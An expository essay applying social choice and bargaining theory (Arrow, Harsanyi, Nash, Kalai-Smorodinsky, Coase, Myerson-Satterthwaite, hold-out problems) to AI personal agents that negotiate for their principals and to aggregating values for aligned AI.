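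Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that strategic misreporting is a general problem for voting rules. Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, people may have any rankings, and at least three options can win. Then either one person always gets their favourite among those options, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Gibbard also proved a broader version that covers procedures other than voting. Unless a procedure has a dictator or at most two possible outcomes, some participants will sometimes have to guess what others will do to choose their own best move.

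A negotiation protocol is a procedure of this kind, so the result applies to personal agents. An agent that always reports its principal's wishes truthfully will sometimes get the principal a worse deal than an agent that misreports them. Krier's homeowners face this temptation when each privately enters the least they would accept to put up with an ugly building. If all the agents exaggerate, the outcome reflects their guesses about one another as well as what people want, and it may differ from an idealized benchmark even if the same rule would have matched it with honest reports.

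The theorem doesn't show how often voters would gain by lying. Human voters rarely know enough about everyone else's ballots to exploit a rule like Borda's, but AI agents that model the other parties well might. A supplier could build agents that never misstate their principals' wishes. Everyone would benefit if all suppliers did this, but each principal would still have a reason to want an exception for their own agent.

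### Why people can still make deals

Neither theorem prevents the delivery firm and the household from agreeing on a fee. They need only one arrangement that both prefer to no deal, which doesn't require a collective ranking of every possible route and payment.

Suppose three siblings must divide £30, and each cares only about their own share. If they decide by majority, a split of 15, 15 and 0 loses to one of 20, 0 and 10, because the first and third siblings gain. That loses to 0, 10 and 20, which loses to the original split. So majority voting can cycle even when everyone's preferences are simple and selfish. If any change instead needs everyone's consent, the cycle disappears, because every change takes money from someone, who will refuse it. But the siblings are then stuck with whatever split they start with, even if it is 15, 15 and 0.

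In 1969, Gibbard kept Arrow's other conditions but dropped the requirement that ties be transitive, so society could be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, while still preferring A to C. He proved that any rule meeting these conditions has a group of "oligarchs" who get their way when they all agree and can each block a preference they oppose. If everyone belongs to the group, the rule closely resembles bargaining in which each party has a veto. It treats people equally but leaves most disputes as ties, which in practice are settled by the disagreement point.

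Bargains also use information that Arrow's framework leaves out. A ranking shows that the firm prefers the direct route and the household prefers clean air, but not that a detour costs the firm £4 while the household would put up with the fumes for £1. Prices convey this difference, although they also depend on how much money people have.

### The trouble with a single collective will

Arrow's theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to describe humanity as having one consistent set of preferences. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) imagined an AI that had corrected everyone's factual beliefs but found that their values still differed. He wanted the AI's goals to meet conditions much like Arrow's, but the theorem shows that rankings alone cannot provide such goals for every set of values people might end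 up with.

The three neighbours could still hold their original rankings however long they reflect. In that case, there is no fact about which option "the neighbours" want beyond what each of them wants and what a particular rule would select. Two reasonable rules may select different options given the same reflective values. Someone can therefore criticise a bargain for differing from what a stated rule would select, but not for differing from a collective will that exists independently of any rule.

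Yudkowsky's version of CEV avoids some of this, because an AI that acts only where wishes cohere doesn't need to rank every possible future.

Arrow's theorem also applies to one part of Krier's proposal, the equal votes on community values. With three or more options, these votes can cycle or reward misreporting, as any other votes can. Better agents could make voting easier and voters better informed, but they couldn't produce a voting rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions.

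### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Some sets of preferences never produce cycles under majority voting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears choose the temperature of a shared pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. Warm beats hot with the votes of Mama and Baby, and beats cold with the votes of Papa and Baby.

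Preferences like these are *single-peaked*. The options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

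The neighbours' preferences don't fit on any such line, which Morreau (2025) leaves as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. With three options in a row, nobody with single-peaked preferences can rank the middle one last. But each of the neighbours' options is last on somebody's list, so none can go in the middle.

The bears reach a compromise without their values converging. They agree only that temperature is the issue. Reflection could make a stable compromise possible by getting people to see a dispute as a choice along a single line, even if their preferred positions stayed as far apart as before. Deliberation sometimes has this effect.

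Single-peakedness also removes the incentive to lie, provided the rule picks the median of the favourites people report. Papa gains nothing by asking for boiling porridge, because he is already on the hot side of the median. Asking for cold porridge could only move the result away from what he wants.

The first drawback is that many disputes don't fit on one line. If the bears also disagree about sugar, cycles can return. The second is that the median ignores how much people care. Suppose three households vote on when evening deliveries must stop, and their favourite times are 6pm, 9pm and 10pm. The result is 9pm, even if deliveries after 6pm make a child in the first household seriously ill and the other two households barely care. A bargain might do better, because the first household could pay the others to accept an earlier time, but only if it has the money.

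### Adding up what people want

The other main way around Arrow's theorem is to measure how much people care. One modest way to do this is to have people grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent" and rank the options by their median grade. This rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, but people need to mean the same thing by the grades. If one agent writes "terrible" where another would write "acceptable", the grades no longer add information beyond each agent's ranking, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies.

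Utility functions go further by giving each option a number. One way to find these numbers is to ask about gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C, then B lies 60% of the way from C to A on their scale. This measures how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to anyone else's. The economist Amartya Sen showed that without some comparison between people, an impossibility like Arrow's remains.

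lukeprog suggested that neuroscience had found a natural unit, since the brain encodes preferences in nerve impulses per second. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai replied that even if each brain uses a particular scale, it would be morally indefensible to add people's preferences up on it. This seems right. A person whose neurons happened to fire faster would count for more, and another commenter pointed out that people who could modify themselves might multiply their own utilities by 100 to gain extra votes.

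The most important positive result comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, set out its assumptions. Each person judges a gamble by its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and society does the same. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to choices:

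*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *w*₁ is the weight on it. The reasoning is roughly as follows. If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. How society values a gamble therefore depends only on each person's expected utility. Since society and individuals both value gambles by their expected utility, that dependence must be linear, which makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities.

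A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), another LessWrong post about Arrow's theorem, thought Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant to CEV. Anyone who built an AI to pursue humanity's goals would presumably want it to handle risk consistently, and Harsanyi's theorem shows what that implies. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's preferences get. If Ana wants a library and Ben wants a swimming pool, which one they get depends on the weights. The theorem's basic condition also allows negative weights, which would count someone's gain as a loss, although stronger versions of the condition rule them out.

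Some people also reject the assumption that society should treat chances as individuals do. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. On Harsanyi's assumptions, if society is indifferent about who gets it, the coin toss is no better than giving it to either person. Yudkowsky's suggestion of tossing a coin over the juice appeals to the fairness that those assumptions leave out.

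Harsanyi hoped to ground comparisons between people in extended preferences, such as a preference for being Ana with a library over being Ben with a swimming pool. Everyone could have such preferences, but they may differ from person to person. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining different people's extended preferences runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives when combining them.

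A common practical answer is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. This also breaks independence. Suppose two residents and a bar owner are choosing a closing time:

| | 9pm | 10pm | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second resident | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bar owner | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.7 | 1 |

The sum favours 10pm. If the council then rules out having no limit, which was losing anyway, 10pm becomes the worst option for each resident and the best for the bar owner. Its score drops to 0 for each resident and rises to 1 for the bar owner. The totals are now 2 for 9pm and 1 for 10pm, so 9pm wins. The bar owner's agent would therefore benefit from keeping the no-limit option under consideration, even though that option would lose.

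In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky questioned whether independence is morally attractive. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money and can spend it to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about. If a bad option disappears, people who had been paying to block it can spend that money elsewhere, so it seems reasonable for the result to change, even though the option may have looked irrelevant. This is a good reason to relax Arrow's last condition, but doing so makes control over the list of options more valuable.

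### Firm majorities and extreme preferences

Rules that look fair in ordinary elections can be dangerous when a powerful AI carries out the result. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives several examples, including one about the Condorcet criterion, which requires a rule to choose any option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option wins every head-to-head vote, so any AI that meets the criterion must choose it, however weakly the majority cares.

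In ordinary politics, a majority with only a weak preference would not risk a civil war to impose it, and constitutions and courts would make imposing it harder. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove both the risk of war and the legal obstacles.

Using chance to break cycles doesn't help the 49%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. For the three neighbours and their plot, it gives each option a one-in-three chance. But when one option beats all the others head-to-head, the lottery always chooses it, so the 49% still lose.

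Adding up utilities protects a minority with strong preferences, but it can give too much influence to one unusual person. Cederborg considers an AI that rescales people's utility functions to have the same variance (spread) and then adds them. One person, Bob, gives a single outcome the maximum score and every other outcome the minimum. Because almost all his scores are identical, their variance is tiny, so rescaling greatly magnifies his preference for that one outcome.

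The effect grows with the number of options. With *N* options, Bob's favourite ends up about √*N* points ahead of everything else. If an ordinary person's scores are spread evenly from worst to best, their best and worst options are about 3.5 points apart after rescaling. With a million options, Bob's lead is about 1,000 points, so he can outvote more than 280 such people even if they all consider his favourite the worst possible outcome. To outvote 8 billion people, he needs about 8 × 10²⁰ options, which is fewer than the number of combinations that 70 yes-or-no decisions about the future produce.

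Few people, if any, have preferences like Bob's, but a personal agent could falsely report a utility function like his on behalf of someone with ordinary preferences, and the reward would be control over everything. Rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1 limits what a single liar can gain, but creates the closing-time problem.

Requiring everyone's consent would stop both the 51% and Bob. Cederborg objects that among billions of people, any action by a powerful AI, including doing nothing, will make things worse for somebody, so no action would count as a Pareto improvement. This objection is persuasive when one AI decides the whole future at once. Agents bargaining over a street have an easier task, but only because some prior rule excludes the objections of people elsewhere who dislike the result.

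Rules about whose objections count can conflict with unanimous preferences. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls his own reading, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer that only the prude read it. Their agents could sign a contract to that effect, but someone would have to verify that the prude had read the book. After reflection, probably neither man would want such a contract, since both are bargaining over what the other reads.

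### One model or many agents

Recent work applies social choice theory mainly to training a single AI model. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give scores that predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that this method amounts to a voting rule when people disagree. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does, by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

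The method also has some of Borda's problems. Adding many near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, and a language model can easily generate paraphrases. In practice, the reward model also has to score all answers using the same limited set of parameters. It may therefore rank answer A below answer B even though everyone consulted preferred A, because fitting other comparisons improved the overall fit more.

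Simple comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Two answers will each win half the comparisons if everyone is indifferent between them, or if half the people passionately want one and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to distinguish such populations.

These results assume that one model must serve everybody, and much of the difficulty goes away when people have separate agents. Ruth's agent can avoid chicken recipes while the farmer's agent recommends them, and nobody has to combine their tastes. Each agent can also ask its principal thousands of questions, so Ruth's should have a good idea of how strongly she feels about one thing compared with another, though not of how her feelings compare with the farmer's.

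The difficulty remains for decisions people have to share, such as whether the farm may expand. It could also arise from the agents' training. If a company trains one model on pooled judgments and then adapts copies to individual customers, every agent starts from the same compromise. A principal with unusual values might then get a less effective advocate than one whose views are close to the average. The theorems about reward models don't establish this, but they give a reason to test for it.

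### Consent that rests on a mistake

People can also agree for bad reasons. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to dying, so fighting is worthwhile only if his chance of winning is above about 83%. Each is 85% sure he will win, though these estimates can't both be right. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel, so both choose to fight.

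Only one of them can win, so they cannot both be right to be so confident. If they had shared what they knew and agreed that the odds were even, each would have expected a payoff of −2 and decided not to compete.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that we shouldn't give unanimity any moral weight when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He calls such unanimity spurious. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. One group hopes that foreign goods and ideas will end the old way of life, while the other wants a little more convenience and is sure it will survive. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

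This is a serious problem for loyal agents. If the duellists had agents that faithfully represented their beliefs and wishes, the agents would arrange the duel, because each man would be better off by his own judgment, which makes it a Pareto improvement. A more careful agent would treat the other side's eagerness as evidence and ask why a man who doesn't want to die is so willing to fight.

*No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test for such deals. Everyone must prefer the deal, and there must be a single set of beliefs under which each of them would prefer it. The duel fails because no probability gives both men a better than five-in-six chance of winning. House insurance passes because a family and an insurer can agree that the risk of fire is one in a thousand and still both want the contract, since the family cares more about avoiding ruin.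 Bargaining agents could run this test before signing anything, provided they were willing to reveal enough about what their principals want.

The test removes deals that depend on contradictory beliefs, but people may share a false belief or each hold only part of the truth. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Someone then asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, so both answer 10%. An observer who knows the set-up can infer from those answers that both drew white, so the total is two and the chance that it is even is 100%.

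Averaging the two answers gives 10%, which is badly wrong even though the two people agree. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) identifies a similar problem with a rule that follows unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities. Even then, those preferences can contradict what everyone would want after pooling their private information. Agents that exchange evidence could therefore reach better deals than agents that exchange only offers, but an agent seeking a good price often has a reason to withhold its evidence.

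Pooling evidence wouldn't remove every conflict between unanimity and individual values either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people whose beliefs are imprecise, such as someone who puts the chance of rain between 20% and 40%. It proves that a unanimity condition called Pareto* can be incompatible with respecting people's tastes even when they all start from the same set of possible probabilities.

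Mongin goes further and argues that unanimity can be spurious even when there is no uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Mongin would again give their agreement no weight. This seems too strict, because people who fully understand a deal and want it for different reasons have made an ordinary compromise. Mongin's view would also discount the agreement between Rawls's Catholic and atheist, who support freedom of conscience for different reasons.

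The 2014 test relies on a similar distinction. It allows trade based on different tastes, on the grounds that tastes, unlike beliefs, cannot be wrong. But tastes can change on reflection, as Ruth's would. If she and the poultry farmer agree about everything the new sheds will do, the sale of her consent passes the test, even though she would later want to undo it.

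## What bargaining theory predicts about the deals agents would reach

In the delivery truck example, a loyal agent on either side could accept any fee between the household's minimum of £1 and the firm's maximum of £4. Bargaining theorists try to predict where in that range the two sides will settle, and when they will fail to settle.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could gain by cooperating. He assumed that they were highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Call the utilities that a deal gives them *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the utilities of having no deal *d*₁ and *d*₂. Among the deals that leave neither person worse off than no deal, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one that makes this product largest:

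(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Each bracket is one person's gain over the disagreement point. If we measure utility in pounds, a fee of *f* gives the delivery firm a gain of 4 − *f* and the household a gain of *f* − 1. The product is largest at £2.50, where each side gains £1.50.

Nash didn't start from the product. He started from four conditions that he thought a solution should meet, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives under their modern names:

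- *Pareto optimality*: no other available deal is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the two people are in interchangeable positions, they get equal utilities.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which deal they reach.
- *Contraction independence*: if some deals they wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

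Only the product rule meets all four conditions. We can choose units so that having no deal is worth 0 to each person and the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery giving a small chance of that deal and otherwise the deal worth 1 to each would have a product above 1. We can then add imaginary deals, none with a total above 2, until the two people's positions are interchangeable. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require them to choose the deal worth 1 to each, and contraction independence requires them to still choose it when the imaginary deals are removed.

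Scale invariance is the biggest obstacle to bargains that match considered values. Utilities have no natural unit, so Nash required that the choice of unit not affect the solution. His solution therefore does not reflect whether one person cares more than the other.

### The same values with different power

Suppose Ana and Ben have one unit of money to split between her library and his swimming pool. Each person's utility is the square root of the share that goes to their own project, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. If Ana's share is *x*, her utility is √*x* and Ben's is √(1 − *x*).

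An idealized benchmark is the split that maximizes the equally weighted sum of the two parties' utilities, √*x* + √(1 − *x*), where *x* is one party's share. That split gives each party 0.50 and a utility of about 0.71. If neither gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution is also 0.50 each.

Now suppose that if the talks fail, Ana can secure 0.36 of the money on her own and the rest is lost. Her disagreement point rises from 0 to √0.36 = 0.6, while Ben's stays at 0. The Nash solution maximizes (√*x* − 0.6) × √(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2*x* − 0.6√*x* − 1 = 0, so √*x* is about 0.873. Ana gets about 0.76 of the money and Ben gets about 0.24.

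Ana and Ben want what they wanted before, and further reflection wouldn't alter the result, because only the balance of power between them has changed. Both would still do better with an equal split than with no deal, and Ana would get a utility of 0.71 rather than 0.6, but she can hold out for more. If she could get 0.8 alone, she would refuse an equal split, and no voluntary bargain could reach the benchmark.

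Suppose instead that neither has anything to fall back on, but Ana cares twice as much as Ben, in whatever units the benchmark uses to compare people. Her utility is now 2√*x*, and the benchmark gives her 0.80. The Nash solution still gives her 0.50, because doubling her utility doubles the product of their utilities at every split, so the same split still has the largest product. The bargained split therefore depends on power but not on how much Ana cares, which is the only one of the two that affects the benchmark.

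### A rival solution, and the cost of caution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of conditions. They objected to contraction independence, and an example shows the problem. Suppose the best even-handed deal available to Ana and Ben is worth 0.75 to each, and the most either could get is 1. The Nash solution is the even-handed deal. Then a new option appears that is worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben. Whatever utility Ana gets, at least as much is now available for Ben as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new option, so the added option lowers Ben's utility from 0.75 to 0.7.

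The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* prevents this. It selects the deal that gives both people the largest equal fraction of their own maximum, meaning the most each could gain from any deal the other would accept. In the example, a lottery between the new option and Ben's favourite deal gives each of them about 0.77.

But changing the solution doesn't remove the influence of power. The table gives Ana's share of the money under four rules. The third, which Kıbrıs calls egalitarian, gives both people the same gain over the disagreement point.

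| Rule | Neither has a fallback | Ana can secure 0.6 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Equal gains | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule that sounds fairest helps Ana most, because it shares out only what the deal adds and lets her keep her head start.

Aversion to risk also weakens a bargainer. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants as high as possible. If neither side minds risk, the Nash solution is 0.5. If the candidate is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution falls to 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.38. People with little money often can't afford to gamble, so an agent that faithfully reported their aversion to risk would get them a worse deal.

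The agent could hide it instead. Under the Nash rule, each side does best to claim as little aversion to risk as it can, whatever the other side does. If two people dividing a single good both bluff this way, they split it equally. The split is still fair despite the bluffing, but only because neither person started with an advantage.

Real bargainers make offers and counter-offers rather than calculating the Nash solution. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing a split until one accepts. As both become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. AI agents may fit this model better than people do. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents are limited by computing power rather than time, so an agent could start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead and keep many negotiations going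 at once. But the agent's principal may still be impatient. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights to a factory cheaply because they need cash now.

### The Coase theorem

Nash assumed that bargainers reach an efficient deal. Under the *Coase theorem*, they should do so if everyone's rights are clear, everyone knows what the others want, and negotiating and enforcing contracts cost nothing. The parties will then make every deal that benefits them all, whoever has the rights at the start.

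Some people make the stronger claim that the starting rights affect only who pays whom, not what happens to the street. This is true only if people's willingness to pay doesn't depend on their wealth, so it fails for the family that had only £3 to spend on keeping the truck away. It can also fail because of the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct this tendency or respect it.

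AI agents would bring bargaining closer to some of Coase's ideal conditions. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut the cost of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. They also expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want. For example, an agent could notice that a buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, and ask about it. This information could make it practical to use matching systems that currently ask people to rank too many options.

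Agents would also create new problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers get more applications than they can read. Sellers may try to confuse the agents by making prices harder to compare, and one person may pose as many people. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents contact contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net benefits fell by 88%.

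Adding prices recovered most of that loss, because agents no longer had to contact everyone to find out who wanted a job most. The exact figures depend on how many messages the simulated contractors could handle, whereas real contractors would have agents of their own. But prices also give richer people more influence.

### What the other side doesn't know

Making negotiation easier doesn't give people a reason to be honest about how much they want a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other. They proved that if the buyer might value the item more or less than the seller does, no bargaining system can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values it more. The proof assumes that the two values are independent, either person can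 walk away, and no outsider adds money.

To see how deals fail, suppose the household's harm from a truck and the firm's saving from using the street are each equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £4. Each side privately names a price. If the firm's offer is higher than the household's demand, the truck passes and the firm pays the average of the two. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the household demands two-thirds of its harm plus £1, and the firm offers two-thirds of its saving plus 33p.

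A household that suffers £1.80 of harm therefore demands £2.20, and a firm that would save £2.40 offers £1.93. The offer is below the demand, so the truck takes the detour, although any fee between £1.80 and £2.40 would have left both better off. In general, a deal happens only if the saving exceeds the harm by at least £1, so 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable deals, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

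Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary system without a subsidy does better on average in this example. The result covers every kind of bargaining, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both sides report honestly to a coordinator who plays their strategies for them. So more intelligent agents can't escape the problem by bargaining more cleverly. An outsider could make every worthwhile deal happen by paying a subsidy, but the subsidy would have to be as large as the expected gains from those deals.

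*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026), which covers deals over several assets at once, still treats private information as a serious obstacle to agreement. But *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can keep the loss to at most half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. On our street, a fixed fee of £2 would capture 75% of the possible gains, and neither side could benefit from lying, because nothing they said would change the fee.

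Agents could also reduce how much information stays private. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that employers and job seekers could commit their agents in advance to ask every lawful question. A candidate could then learn about maternity leave without revealing a personal interest in it. The delivery firm's private information might also come out, if its agent could prove what a detour costs. Firms with small savings would want to prove it to get a low fee, and households would learn to suspect the firms that stayed silent. But nobody can prove how much they hate noise. Shahidi and colleagues also expect consumers' agents to withhold some information to get better prices.

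### Hold-outs and bargaining clubs

A deal is harder to reach when it needs many people's consent. For example, a developer might need ten plots of land, each worth £100,000 to its owner. The complete site is worth £1.5 million to the developer, but an incomplete one is worth only what its plots would fetch separately. Once nine owners have sold for £100,000 each, the tenth can demand up to £600,000, so each owner wants to sell last.

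One response is to buy in secret. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers wouldn't raise their prices. Krier's response is an arrangement he calls the bargaining club, which turns homeowners' private minimums into a single offer. He argues that members do best by reporting their minimums honestly. Everyone receives a common price, so entering too high a figure wouldn't increase a member's payment and would risk preventing the deal.

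This depends on how the club sets the common price. Suppose three members have minimum prices of £10,000, £12,000 and £30,000. If every member must get at least their minimum, the price has to be £30,000 each, and the third member can raise it by exaggerating. If the price is the average of their figures, about £17,300, the club overrides the third member's refusal. The club could instead fix a price before members give their figures, and go ahead only if everyone accepts. Members would then have no reason to lie, but one refusal would end the deal. If each member has an independent 95% chance of accepting, a club of 100 agrees less than 1% of the time.

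Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows what the proposal is worth to them and these values are independent. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group accepts a worthwhile proposal goes to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the proposal is worthwhile.

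The reason is that each person's answer matters less in a larger group. Suppose a project is worth £25,000 to a developer and affects 1,000 households. Half would lose £10 each and half £30 each, but only the household itself knows its loss. The total loss is about £20,000, so the project should go ahead. But a household that would lose £10 can claim to lose £30, and one claim among 1,000 will hardly ever stop the project. To make honesty worthwhile, the developer would have to pay that household almost £30 as well. In total, the developer would pay nearly £30,000, which is more than the project is worth.

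Krier's clubs would therefore work best when they are small or when their members don't each have a veto. They might also work when the members' losses are closely related. If fumes affect everyone on a street in much the same way, one household's report can be checked against the others.

### Making people pay for their own valuations

Krier has a second defence against hold-outs, modelled on a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. People who set a high price on their consent would regularly pay a percentage of that price. At 5%, a homeowner who demanded £50,000 to accept an ugly building would pay £2,500 a year.

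This would discourage bluffing, but a resident who truly needs £50,000 to make up for losing the view would pay the same £2,500. A poorer resident might have to enter a lower figure and risk losing the view for less than it is worth to them. The tax also doesn't automatically make people honest. They still gain by exaggerating their losses when the rate is low and a developer is likely to make an offer, and by understating them when the rate is high and an offer is unlikely.

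The tax avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by dropping its assumption that people can refuse to trade without losing anything. That may be reasonable, since a right to block every change can do a lot of harm, but the residents no longer have the full right they started with.

Krier also wants any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people who would have benefited from it, such as future tenants. This goes further, because residents who must pay to keep a building out have in effect lost the right to refuse it. The tenants' agents would have a reason to exaggerate their principals' losses. Both proposals might improve efficiency, but partly by redistributing rights, which Krier regards as a matter for law and democratic politics.

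### Staying out, and switching sides

Public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, give people a reason to avoid the negotiation. Say five households would each gain £30 from a noise barrier that costs £100. If four of them split the cost, each pays £25 and comes out £5 ahead. The fifth gets the full £30 for nothing, so each household would rather stay out and let the other four pay.

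Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary system must let people choose whether to participate before the bargaining starts. In their model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium. AI agents would make these costs tiny but not zero, so their bargaining could still fail to reach an efficient outcome.

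People seem to behave somewhat better than Dixit and Olson's model predicts. In an experiment based on it, Hong and Lim (2016) found that voluntary participation reduced efficiency, but by less than predicted, especially in larger groups. This is encouraging only if agents copy their principals' willingness to contribute. An agent that always sought the best deal for its principal might stay out more often than the principal would.

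People who do take part may keep changing partners. Suppose a factory will pay £30,000 to send lorries through an area, and it needs permission from any two of three streets. However the three streets divide the money, some pair gets £20,000 or less between them. That pair could leave the third street out and take the whole £30,000. The third street can then tempt one of them away with a better split, and so on. Krier hopes that agents will form coalitions almost instantly, but speed alone would make the streets switch partners faster. Binding contracts would stop the cycle, but they would favour whichever two streets signed first.

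Krier imagines 10,000 residents naming a single, non-negotiable price for accepting a factory's emissions. A coalition like this could counter a large company's power. But if the company also made a non-negotiable offer, the two could easily be incompatible, and both sides would end up at the disagreement point.

### Parties too powerful to bind themselves

All of this assumes that someone can enforce contracts. Without enforcement, two sides can miss a deal that would benefit both, even when they agree about the facts and can negotiate easily. In a simple example, merchants can spend £100 on a harbour that will bring in £150. Their ruler promises to take only £20, which would leave the merchants £30 ahead. Once the harbour exists, though, no court can stop the ruler from taking the whole £150. The merchants expect this, so they don't build.

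The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that societies keep inefficient policies and institutions because people who hold political power can't commit to future actions. No outside body can force them to keep their promises. They therefore choose policies that serve themselves at the expense of society, even when a more efficient policy combined with compensation could leave everyone better off.

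*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment on this problem, found that giving players more ways to commit themselves led to better outcomes for the group. This held even when only some players could make commitments, and when using them required redistributing political power.

Krier accepts that the problem is difficult, but replies that public records of agents' deals would make theft and bribery more obvious, and that AI could audit public spending, settle disputes and detect when companies have captured their regulators. These measures would help citizens who can already remove a government or take it to court, but would do less against a ruler who controls the courts, the auditors and the computers the agents run on.

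Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggest that superintelligent AI might make contracts unbreakable. That would solve the merchants' problem if the ruler couldn't switch the AI off. But the ruler would have to accept the AI before using it to make promises, and a ruler who expected to do better without it might refuse.

### When the bargain takes place

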